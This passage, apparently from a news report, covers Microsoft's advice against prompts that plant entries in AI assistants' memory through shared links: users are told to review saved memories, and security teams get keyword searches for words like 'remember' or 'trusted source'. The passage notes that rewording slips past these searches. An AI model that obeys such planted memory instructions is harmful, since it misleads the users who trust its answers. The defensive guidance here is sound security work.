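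Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also gives security teams searches that check email and chat messages for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". These searches would catch the prompts in the report, but a company could easily write a prompt without those words.
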